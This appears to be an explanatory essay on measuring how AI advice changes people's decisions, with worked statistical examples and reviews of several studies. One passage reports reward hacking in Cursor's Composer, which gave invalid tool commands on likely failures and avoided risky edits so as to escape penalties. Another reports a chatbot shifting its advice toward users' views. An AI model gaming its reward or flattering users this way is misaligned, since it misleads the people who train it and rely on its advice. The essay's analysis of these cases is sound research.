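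In one of their examples, a language model writes personalized pitches asking people to support a loan. An analyst wants to know whether concrete pitches work better than vague ones. In the invented figures below, the system prepares two pitches for each person and sends one at random.

| Pitches prepared | Supported the loan after a concrete pitch | Supported the loan after a vague pitch |
|---|---|---|
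| Both concrete | 240 of 400 | – |
| Both vague | – | 120 of 400 |
| One of each | 48 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Everyone | 288 of 500 (57.6%) | 165 of 500 (33.0%) |

An analyst who knew only which pitch each person received would credit concrete pitches with an advantage of almost 25 points. Most of that gap exists because the system prepares concrete pitches for people who were more likely to support the loan anyway. Only the 200 people for whom it prepared one pitch of each kind were in a real experiment, and among them the advantage is 3 points. That comparison doesn't depend on why the system chose those pitches, so even an unrecorded trait can't bias it.

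Ordinary logs don't contain enough information for this. For each use, the operator must also record:

- at least one response that the system could have given but didn't
- how likely that response was compared with the one the person saw.

The second item matters when the system is more likely to send one pitch than the other. If it had an 80% chance of sending the concrete pitch and a 20% chance of sending the vague one, the analyst weights each person who received the concrete pitch by 1 ÷ 0.8 and each person who received the vague one by 1 ÷ 0.2. Some language models output the probabilities needed for these weights.

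If a model doesn't report the probability of each kind of response, the analyst can estimate it by rerunning the model on the same input. Athey and colleagues suggest doing this until the kind of response the person saw has appeared a fixed number of times, perhaps five to ten. If the person saw a concrete pitch and the fifth one appears on the 20th run, the weight is 20 ÷ 5, or 4. On average, this procedure gives the correct weight.

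The reruns must use the same version of the model, the same settings and the same input, including whatever the system knew about the user. The operator has to save all of these, and the analysis becomes impossible if the developer withdraws the model. Analysts can partly check that nothing has changed by comparing the reruns with the original responses. If reruns for a group of users produce a concrete pitch 70% of the time, about 70% of those users should have received one. If the system nearly always gives a person the same kind of response, that person adds almost no information, and Athey and colleagues recommend leaving such cases out.

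The 3 points are the effect of sending the concrete pitches that this system writes, which may also contain more stories or more appeals to guilt. Making a given pitch more concrete without changing anything else could have a different effect. Athey and colleagues demonstrate the method on a constructed example, so its performance on records from a working system is still unknown.

For advice, the method would estimate the effect of giving one recommendation instead of another, but not the effect of following it. To estimate that, the operator would also have to record what each person did, which is difficult when someone decides after the chat ends. The method could measure the harm from wrong advice without anyone deliberately giving it, because a model that usually answers a question sensibly sometimes answers it badly. But a developer who discovers such answers should fix them, even though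 that would end the experiment.

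## Open-ended advice from language models

Suppose an employee asks a chatbot how to get a pay rise. It suggests that she list her achievements, ask for 8% and speak to her manager before the annual review. She replies that 8% feels greedy, and the chatbot suggests 5%. She waits until the review, brings her list, asks for 5% and gets it. She used the advice, but an analyst recording adherence has to decide whether the recommendation was 8% or 5%, and whether acting on only some of the suggestions counts as following it.

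A chatbot's recommendation depends partly on what the user types, so a silent deployment can't record what the chatbot would have advised in a conversation that never took place. This problem doesn't arise with a bail tool, which computes the same recommendation for a case whether or not anyone sees it.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a conversation can change a model's advice. Participants had a chance of winning £97 and decided how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided without a discussion. When the researchers put the decision directly to the model, it gave the charity the full £97 in 20 out of 20 tries. In the conversations, it named an amount only 63.9% of the time, and those amounts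 averaged £36.7, almost the same as human advisers suggested.

Maier and colleagues think the model accommodated the users' views. It affirmed what the user was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. A user's choice can therefore match the advice because the model changed its advice to suit the user. If someone who meant to give £30 persuades the chatbot to lower its recommendation to £35 and then gives £35, an analyst would record perfect adherence to advice that raised the donation by £5.

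Participants found the model more convincing than human advisers, but they didn't give more after talking to it. Donations averaged £25.8 with the model's advice, £28.3 with a person's and £30.4 with none. The 95% confidence interval for the model's effect, compared with no advice, runs from about £10 less to £1 more, so the paper's title is too strong in claiming that neither kind of advice changes behaviour. Participants with an adviser had to state a preference before the conversation, which may have led some to stick to it.

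### Three measures of uptake

Researchers have three main ways to measure how much of a chatbot's advice people use.

| Measure | What researchers record | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Whether the person says she followed the advice | She may misremember, try to please the researchers, or say yes after following one easy suggestion |
| Distance | How far the final choice is from the recommended one | The advice must be a number or a list of numbers, and it must stay fixed |
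| Coding of actions | Which suggestions match something the person did | Coders may disagree about what counts as a match, and they need to know what happened after the chat |

The employee would probably report that she followed the advice. Her distance from it is zero or 3 percentage points, depending on which figure the analyst uses. A coder would find two matches out of three, but if the employee had already written the list of achievements, one of those matches was not due to the chatbot. Researchers can't tell from any of the three measures what a person would have done without the advice, so they still need a comparison group.

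Language models now do much of the coding of conversations, and researchers have to check their work. Maier and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 code every conversation, and a research assistant independently coded a tenth of them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. They dropped five features with a kappa below 0.60, and the rest scored between 0.79 and 0.91. This makes the coding of what people said in the chats fairly trustworthy, but what they did afterwards is harder to code because the chat log ends before they act.

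### How far people moved their pensions

Measuring the distance between a person's decision and the advice works best when the advice is a set of numbers. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products. Participants then saw an AI-generated portfolio and could revise their own. A computer simulation of each portfolio's returns determined a small real bonus.

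The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to see an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo and the other half to see a conservative one from GPT-4o. Within each group, a random half also saw a short explanation. All participants received fixed text and could not ask questions, so the experiment does not cover conversation with the model.

Choi and colleagues measured the distance between a participant's portfolio and the recommended one by taking the difference in each product's share, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. A portfolio that matches the recommendation except that 30% of the money is in one product instead of another is 0.42 away from it (the square root of 0.3² + 0.3²).

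The average distance fell from 0.52 before the advice to 0.41 after it, or by 21%. In a regression that predicts final distance from starting distance, the coefficient on starting distance is 0.925. It would be easy to conclude that people kept 92.5% of their original distance and closed only 7.5% of it. But the coefficient is the slope of a line. It means that if two otherwise similar participants start 0.10 apart in their distance from the advice, they finish about 0.09 apart on average. How far people moved also depends on the height of the line, which we can work out from the two averages:

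| Starting distance | Predicted final distance | Distance closed | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 31% |
| 0.52 (average) | 0.41 | 0.11 | 21% |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 16% |

Participants who began far from the recommendation moved only slightly further than those who began close to it, and closed a smaller share of the gap. If everyone had closed 21% of the gap, the slope would have been 0.79, which is below the estimated slope's 95% confidence interval of about 0.84 to 1.01.

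We can't tell from the slope how far people moved, because it would be exactly 1 if nobody moved and also if everybody moved 0.11 closer. It also doesn't show whether the advice caused the movement, because no group reconsidered its portfolios without advice.

The fall in distance also understates how much of the advice people used. Suppose the recommended portfolio is 10 steps north of where a participant starts, and she walks 5 steps north and 5 steps east. She has made half of the recommended move but is still about 7 steps away, so her distance has fallen by only 29%. The 81% of participants who revised their portfolios likewise made about half of the recommended move on average, along with changes the AI hadn't suggested. If everyone else is counted as zero, the average participant made 41% of the move, almost twice the 21% fall in distance.

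The random assignment gives a better measure of influence. The aggressive recommendation put 40 percentage points more of the balance into high-risk products than the conservative one. Participants who saw the aggressive recommendation ended up with 13.7 points more in those products than those who saw the conservative one, which is 34% of the difference between the two recommendations. Across all eleven products, the figure was 37% (95% confidence interval 30% to 43%). People who would have taken more risk on a second look should be equally common in both groups, so they can't explain this result.

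Participants weren't clearly better off with either recommendation. The aggressive one led to higher expected returns and more risk, but the researchers found no difference in the Sharpe ratio, which measures extra return relative to risk. They couldn't estimate the display effect because every group received advice.

The advice had somewhat more influence with a short explanation (41%) than without one (32%), but the difference could be due to chance. Bad explanations may matter more, since *Tailored to you* (2026) describes another experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with a poor justification.

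The researchers partly chose what counted as "the AI's recommendation". They ran each model 100 times and used its most common portfolio, which GPT-4 Turbo produced 32 times and GPT-4o only 16 times. Most people who asked GPT-4o the same question would have received a different portfolio.

### Following personal advice without feeling better

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a much larger trial of advice given in conversation. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight randomly assigned groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a ninth discussed hobbies.

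Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people in the eight advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot also made suggestions to the hobby group, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them.

The 16-point difference doesn't measure how many people the personal advice influenced, since the two groups received different advice, and trying a new board game may be easier than having a difficult talk with a partner. The 75.6% also includes people who would have done the same thing anyway. They could be a large share if people said yes after acting on just one suggestion. Suppose a conversation contains ten unrelated suggestions, and the user would have had a 13% chance of doing each one without advice. She would still do at least one of them 75% of the time.

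To measure how a model's suggestions affect what people do, researchers could have it write specific suggestions for everyone based on an initial questionnaire, show them to a random half, and later ask both halves whether they had done each thing. This would be a form of silent deployment, but it would miss suggestions that came up only in conversation.

The trial randomized whether the chatbot was given personal details such as the user's age and questionnaire answers. Reported adherence was 77.7% with these details and 73.6% without them. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the details let the chatbot fit its advice to the user's situation. But the details may also have made it better at suggesting what the user already planned to do, which would raise adherence without giving the chatbot more influence.

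Just after the conversation, people who received personal advice felt slightly worse than those who had chatted about hobbies. Most said they had followed the advice, but by the follow-up they were on average no better off than the hobby group. The difference on a combined well-being score was −0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04).

The two findings are compatible. Some people would have taken the same steps anyway, and many of the steps may have been too small to affect a score that covers mood, sleep, work and social life. The advice may also have helped a minority. If it changed what one person in five did and raised each of their scores by 0.2, the average would rise by 0.04, just within the interval. Because everyone talked to a chatbot, we can't tell from the trial whether personal advice is better than no conversation at all.

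In the advice groups, well-being improved more among people who followed the advice than among those who didn't (by 0.11 at the follow-up). The gap was at least as large in the hobby group, at 0.17, but an analyst who looked only at the advice groups would have missed this and reached a more favorable conclusion about the advice. As with the men who took their placebos faithfully, people who follow advice seem to differ from those who don't. Luettgau and colleagues mention that followers may be more motivated to change their lives, or more inclined to give researchers the answers they expect.

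Luettgau and colleagues also warn that people relied on the chatbot no less when the stakes were higher, since reported adherence stayed above 60% even for high-stakes advice. The worry is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak because a language model graded the stakes of the most important advice in each conversation, and the user may have followed less important advice. Someone whose chatbot suggested changing careers and updating her CV could truthfully report following the advice if she had only updated the CV.

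### Strong and weak businesses in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues measured business results instead of asking people whether they had followed advice. In 2023 they recruited 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, whose businesses included farms, restaurants, clothing shops and internet cafés, according to Columbia Business School. A randomly chosen half could ask a GPT-4 assistant for business advice over WhatsApp.

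The assistant had no detectable average effect on revenue and profit. Afterwards, monthly profits averaged 25,987 Kenyan shillings among owners with the assistant and 25,699 among the others. But the average concealed a difference between businesses that had been doing well before the trial and those that had been doing badly:

| Performance before the trial | Estimated effect of the assistant | p-value, corrected for multiple tests |
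|---|---|---|
| Below the median | almost 10% worse | 0.02 |
| Above the median | over 15% better | 0.09 |

The evidence that weaker businesses lost is firmer than the evidence that stronger ones gained, so the published abstract says only that high performers "may have benefited". The summary of *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), a magazine article by the same researchers, states without qualification that the assistant increased strong businesses' revenues and profits by 15%.

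The published paper rejects the explanation that weaker owners got worse advice because they asked different questions. Weaker and stronger owners asked about similar things. Questions about new business ideas made up around a fifth of the total in each group, and the largest difference for any of the ten topics was about 5 percentage points. The assistant's answers also covered similar topics in both groups. ICTworks' *Wow! ChatGPT Business Advice Helps High-Performing Kenyan Entrepreneurs* (2024), an article about an early version of the study, had attributed the weaker owners' losses to asking about harder problems.

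However, owners who ask about similar topics may get advice of different quality. One owner might write only "How do I get more customers?" while another also describes her prices, location and competitors, which gives the assistant much more information. To check whether the advice differed in quality, independent experts could rate the answers without knowing which group each owner belonged to.

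Otis and colleagues conclude that the groups differed in which advice they chose to use. In their illustration, the assistant suggests both good and bad ideas, such as renting out new gaming accessories and cutting prices. Suppose the accessories would raise profits by 15% and the price cut would lower them by 10%. If two owners receive both suggestions, and one rents out accessories while the other cuts prices, each has followed 50% of the advice, but the first gains 15% and the second loses 10%.

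This explanation fits the results, but the groups could also have differed in how much money they had. A struggling owner might recognize that new accessories are the better idea but cut prices because she can't afford to buy any. The same price cut might do more damage to a business with thin margins. The magazine article's summary attributes the weaker owners' losses to poor judgment, which goes further than the evidence. Researchers could test that claim by having an experienced adviser remove the bad suggestions for a random group of owners. If weaker businesses in that group no longer lost money, poor selection would be the likely cause.

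The assistant's design does help show whether its answers changed what owners did. It had no information about an owner except what she typed. If two owners sent the same messages and got different answers, their skill or wealth couldn't explain the difference. Across many such pairs, any average difference in what the owners did next would therefore be an effect of the advice. Owners rarely send identical messages, so the analyst has to control for everything in a message that could affect the answer, not just its topic.

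### Medical questions from the public

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and others gave members of the public written medical cases and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used a chatbot and others did not. The researchers also gave the cases directly to the same language models. The models alone identified relevant conditions much more often than people using them did, and people with a chatbot did no better than people without one.

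The accuracy was lost in two places. Some users left out important details, so the chatbot didn't suggest the right condition. In other conversations it did suggest the right one, but the user didn't include it in the final answer. This invented example shows how researchers can measure each loss:

| Stage | Right condition present, out of 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Model's answer when given the full case | 90 |
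| Chatbot's messages to the user | 65 |
| User's final answer | 40 |
| Final answer of people without a chatbot | 40 |

Here, 25 right answers are lost because of what users typed, and another 25 because of what they did with the replies. A chatbot that asked more questions might recover some of the first 25. Recovering the others might require a shorter or clearer list of possible conditions. The Nairobi clinicians avoided part of this problem because their assistant read the patient record directly and they had the training to judge its warnings.

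The models that Bean and his co-authors tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, date from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but researchers have to test them with people to find out. A higher score on written cases wouldn't show this, because it would change only the top row of the table.

Researchers studying open-ended advice have to keep everyone they randomized in the analysis. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested AI agents that help people prepare for real medical appointments. Its main analysis includes only people who had at least one substantive health conversation with their assigned agent. That is sensible for studying conversations, but it could make a discouraging agent look more helpful than it is. If an agent's opening message discourages all but confident users from continuing, those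 who remain may be better prepared for their appointments whatever the agent tells them.

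## Training a system on what people accepted or overrode

Developers can train the next version of a system on the choices people made with the current one. One way is reinforcement learning, which assigns a numerical reward to each piece of advice. If the reward depends on whether people accept the advice, the system learns to predict what they will agree to, which is often what they were going to do anyway.

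In this invented example, an assistant for shop owners can suggest either restocking the best-selling product (X) or cutting prices (Y).

| | X: restock | Y: cut prices |
|---|---|---|
| Owners who do it after the suggestion | 95% | 40% |
| Owners who would do it without the suggestion | 94% | 5% |
| Change in behaviour | 1 point | 35 points |
| Monthly profit with the action | $600 | $480 |
| Monthly profit without the action | $400 | $500 |
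| Effect of the suggestion on average profit | +$2 | −$7 |

Rewarding an assistant for acceptance would favor X, even though X changes the decision of only one owner in 100. Rewarding it for the profits of owners who accept doesn't solve this. For every 100 suggestions, the reward would be $57,000 for X and $19,200 for Y, mostly because X's total includes profits from the 94 owners who would have restocked anyway.

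Rewarding changes in behaviour favours Y by 35 points to 1, but each owner whom Y persuades loses $20. If cutting prices raised profits by $20 instead, Y would be worth $7 per suggestion and would be the better choice, even though its acceptance rate and the change in behaviour would be the same. The developer therefore needs the display effect, which depends on the change in behaviour and the effect of the action among the people persuaded, neither of which is recorded in a log of accepted suggestions.

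### Code completion at Cursor

Cursor, which makes a code editor, describes training its Tab model on whether programmers accept its suggestions in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025). The model predicts a programmer's next edit whenever she types or moves the cursor, and she accepts it by pressing Tab. Jain reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day and that Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next round of training.

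Jain illustrates the reward with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore benefits the model only when p is above 25%. With these numbers, X in the shop example would earn 0.70 and Y 0.15. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible edits elsewhere in the code.

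The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes over the same amount of work, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and benefited mostly from having fewer unwanted ones to dismiss.

That is a real benefit, and acceptance is a better reward here than it would be for a business adviser, because Tab can save a programmer typing even if she would have written the same code. But Cursor doesn't report how much time programmers saved, what they would have written without suggestions, or whether the code they accepted had more bugs. A programmer who accepts a plausible line because that is quicker than thinking of a better one raises the acceptance rate but makes the code worse.

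Cursor later used a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that, in tests comparing versions of the model, the new version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and users sent dissatisfied replies 3.13% less often. Whether an edit stays is closer to an outcome than whether the user first accepted it, but users may have made some of those edits themselves without the model.

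Composer also learned to avoid low rewards. Cursor had discarded training examples in which the model gave an invalid command to one of its tools, so the model learned to give invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the training. Jackson and colleagues argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward must mean a better model. That is right, but acceptance can fail to capture what users want even when nobody games it, as with suggestion X.

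### When people follow advice only sometimes

A developer could instead train the system to find the best decision in each case and leave people free to follow it or not. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) shows how this can go wrong when one decision leads to another. In the paper's model, a person follows the advice with probability θ at each step and otherwise does what she would have done without it.

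Suppose a doctor can prescribe a standard drug, which cures 80% of patients, or a new one whose dose needs adjusting after a month. The new drug cures 90% if she adjusts the dose and 40% if she doesn't. Without advice, she prescribes the standard drug, and she never adjusts the dose of the new one. The best decisions are to prescribe the new drug and then adjust it. If a tool recommends both steps,

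cure rate = (1 − θ) × 80% + θ × [θ × 90% + (1 − θ) × 40%]

| Chance of following each piece of advice (θ) | Cured if the tool recommends the new drug | Cured if it recommends the standard drug |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 100% | 90% | 80% |

A doctor who follows half of the tool's advice puts half of her patients on the new drug, then forgets to adjust the dose for half of those patients. The tool should recommend the new drug only if θ is above 80%.

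Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that advice chosen without accounting for θ, the probability that people follow it, can leave them arbitrarily worse off than their usual practice, while the best advice for the true θ never leaves them worse off. The size of the loss depends on what people do when they don't follow the advice. In a simulated machine-repair problem, failing to account for θ reduced the return by up to 13% of what was achievable if people otherwise never repaired the machine, but by at most about 4% if they repaired it once it broke.

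θ is not the adherence rate. In the thousand-patient example, adherence was 70%, but only 400 patients had doctors who would otherwise have departed from the advice. It changed the decision for 100 of them, so θ was 25%. A developer who used 70% would recommend plans that need far more follow-through than doctors would give them.

A single θ is also a simplification. *Policy Learning with Observational Data*, a 2026 paper on hepatitis C treatment, lets predicted adherence differ between treatments. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) models the fatigue that frequent recommendations can cause, which makes patients less likely to follow later ones. Drivers may also follow advice only partly, for example by accelerating less than a car recommends. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) therefore gives each possible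 action a probability that depends on the advice and the situation.

### Advice for the cases it can change

In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, θ doesn't affect the best advice if each decision is separate from the next, as when a doctor reads one X-ray after another. This is because the model assumes that whether the person follows the advice doesn't depend on her private information. McLaughlin and Spiess drop that assumption. If people know when to ignore the advice, the designer should choose it for its effect on the decisions it will change.

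In an experiment to test this, 1,083 online participants each decided whether to hire 25 invented applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type. All applicants for engineering jobs were good hires, compared with 60% of applicants for sales jobs and 40% for communications jobs.

A "predictive" algorithm recommended the decision that was right for most applicants of each personality type. A "complementary" one ignored the engineers, whom participants could recognize as good hires without help, and recommended the decision that was right for most of the other applicants of each type. The two gave different advice only on type E, because most type-E applicants were good hires but most of those outside engineering were not.

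| Recommendations | Overrides | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.5% |
| Predictive | 19.7% | 76.2% |
| Complementary | 25.6% | 81.6% |

Participants overrode the complementary algorithm more often than the predictive one, but they made better decisions with the complementary one. Two other versions, which gave no advice about some personality types, produced results in between. A developer who trained on acceptance would have chosen the predictive algorithm, the least helpful of the four.

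McLaughlin and Spiess could design the complementary algorithm because they had decided what participants would know and which applicants were good, which a real employer cannot do. For an employer that has recorded only unaided decisions, they propose recommending the opposite of people's usual choice where the opposite does better on average, and otherwise making no recommendation. The employer would need some way to estimate how rejected applicants would have performed, despite selective labels. The proposal also assumes that people are at least as likely to switch to the recommended choice when their own is wrong as when it is right. Judge Ortiz, who mostly changed her decision when the score was wrong, would violate this assumption.

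Another proposal is to assign several recommendation rules at random, including one that never gives advice, and then use whichever rule leads to the best outcomes for each kind of case. This relies on data rather than guesses about how people respond, but it assumes that they will respond the same way to the final mixture of rules.

### Which advice to give and which action works

A system can run such a comparison continuously with a bandit algorithm, which chooses among options and learns from the results. Della Penna (2026) argues in *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?* that the developer must first decide what the algorithm should learn. One goal is to find the recommendation that leads to the best outcomes, given how people respond to it now. Another is to find the action that would work best if the system could assign it directly. These goals are the same if people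 always do what the system recommends.

They conflict when people know something that the system doesn't. Suppose half of patients need drug 1 and half need drug 2, and the doctor can tell which but the system can't. If the system tells the doctor to use their judgment, every patient gets the right drug, but assigning one drug to everyone helps only half. In another of Della Penna's examples, the way people respond to the advice limits the benefit of a good treatment. The best recommendation scores 0.69 out of 1, but assigning the best treatment directly would score 0.90. Today's patients would gain most from the best recommendation, but future patients might gain more if the hospital changed how it chooses treatments.

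To learn which recommendation to give, the system has to vary its recommendations at random and compare the average outcomes, but it doesn't need a record of what people did with them. To learn which action works, it must also record what each person did. The ratio from the sertraline example then gives the effect only for patients whose drug the advice changes.

Della Penna extends such a result to all patients by assuming that one drug's average advantage over another is the same however doctors respond to the advice. That assumption fails in the "use your judgment" example, where the best drug depends on what the doctor knows. The random recommendations must also change enough treatments. If they changed the drug for 5% of patients instead of 50%, the developer would need about 100 times as many patients for an equally precise estimate. An organization that can randomize the action itself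 avoids this problem, as Cowgill's company did by guaranteeing interviews.

Della Penna's algorithm, BRACE, does not name a best treatment when the data are too weak. In one simulation with weak data, other methods chose the wrong treatment in 10% to 70% of runs. But BRACE can learn slowly. On an easy problem, it lost about 167 units of reward while learning which recommendation was best, compared with about 1 for a simple method. Each simulation had only ten runs, and none involved real people.

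Training can also go wrong when a developer credits each outcome to the action the person took instead of the recommendation the system gave. In one simulation, methods that did this settled on a recommendation worth 0.66 when the best was worth 0.81. The reason is confounding. For example, a doctor who overrides advice to use one drug may know that another suits this patient better.

### The cost of withholding advice

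To measure how advice changes decisions, a developer has to withhold it from some people, who may be worse off without it. Suppose a hospital group hides a tool's advice in a random 5% of 500,000 cases. If the advice raises the share of good outcomes by 1 percentage point, this holdout results in 250 fewer good outcomes. If the advice lowers the share by 1 point, the holdout results in 250 more, and removing the tool would add another 4,750 in the next 500,000 cases. With about 80% good outcomes, the holdout would measure the effect to within about half a point, which is precise enough to distinguish a 1-point gain from a 1-point loss.

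The objection is much stronger for urgent warnings. In Penda's silent group, a patient died after the assistant produced a warning that the clinician never saw. A developer can reasonably exempt warnings of immediate danger, withhold only advice whose benefit is in doubt, and end the holdout once it is clear whether the advice helps. Withholding a suggestion may do almost no harm if people would have done the same thing without it, as with the recommendations that Spotify dropped.

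Silent deployment before launch largely avoids the objection, because nobody is using the advice yet. The shop assistant's developer would learn that 94% of owners restock and 5% cut prices without a suggestion, but not that 95% would restock and 40% would cut prices if the assistant suggested it. The 94% and 5% also become less reliable after launch, because owners' habits change.

Developers can compare cases with and without advice over the same period by using a small holdout, in which the system records its advice but doesn't show it. They can keep the same people in the holdout throughout so that those people don't apply what they learned from the tool to cases without advice. With chatbots, whose advice depends on the conversation, developers can compare different replies the model might have given by chance.

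For each case, the developer should record at least:

- the advice, including any that the system computed but didn't show
- whether the person saw it
- the probability that she would see it, set before the random choice
- what she decided, in enough detail to distinguish a partial change from a rejection
- the outcome, or a note that her decision prevented anyone from observing it.

Comparisons can mislead if they ignore the probability that each person would receive a recommendation. *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026) describes a system that might tell workers to seek shade for ten minutes. It sends this advice with a set probability to workers whose health has dropped past a threshold, and never to the others. Comparing everyone who received the advice with everyone who didn't would make resting in the shade look dangerous.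 An analyst who knows the probabilities can leave out workers who had no chance of receiving the advice.

The same records allow the developer to replace acceptance with a better reward. If e is the probability of showing a suggestion and Y is the outcome, then

reward = Y ÷ e if the person saw the suggestion, or −Y ÷ (1 − e) if she did not

The average of this over many shop owners is +$2 for X and −$7 for Y, which are the true effects of the two suggestions on profit. If the assistant shows a suggestion 95% of the time, each case where it hides the suggestion counts 20 times, so the developer needs a large number of cases before the average is reliable.
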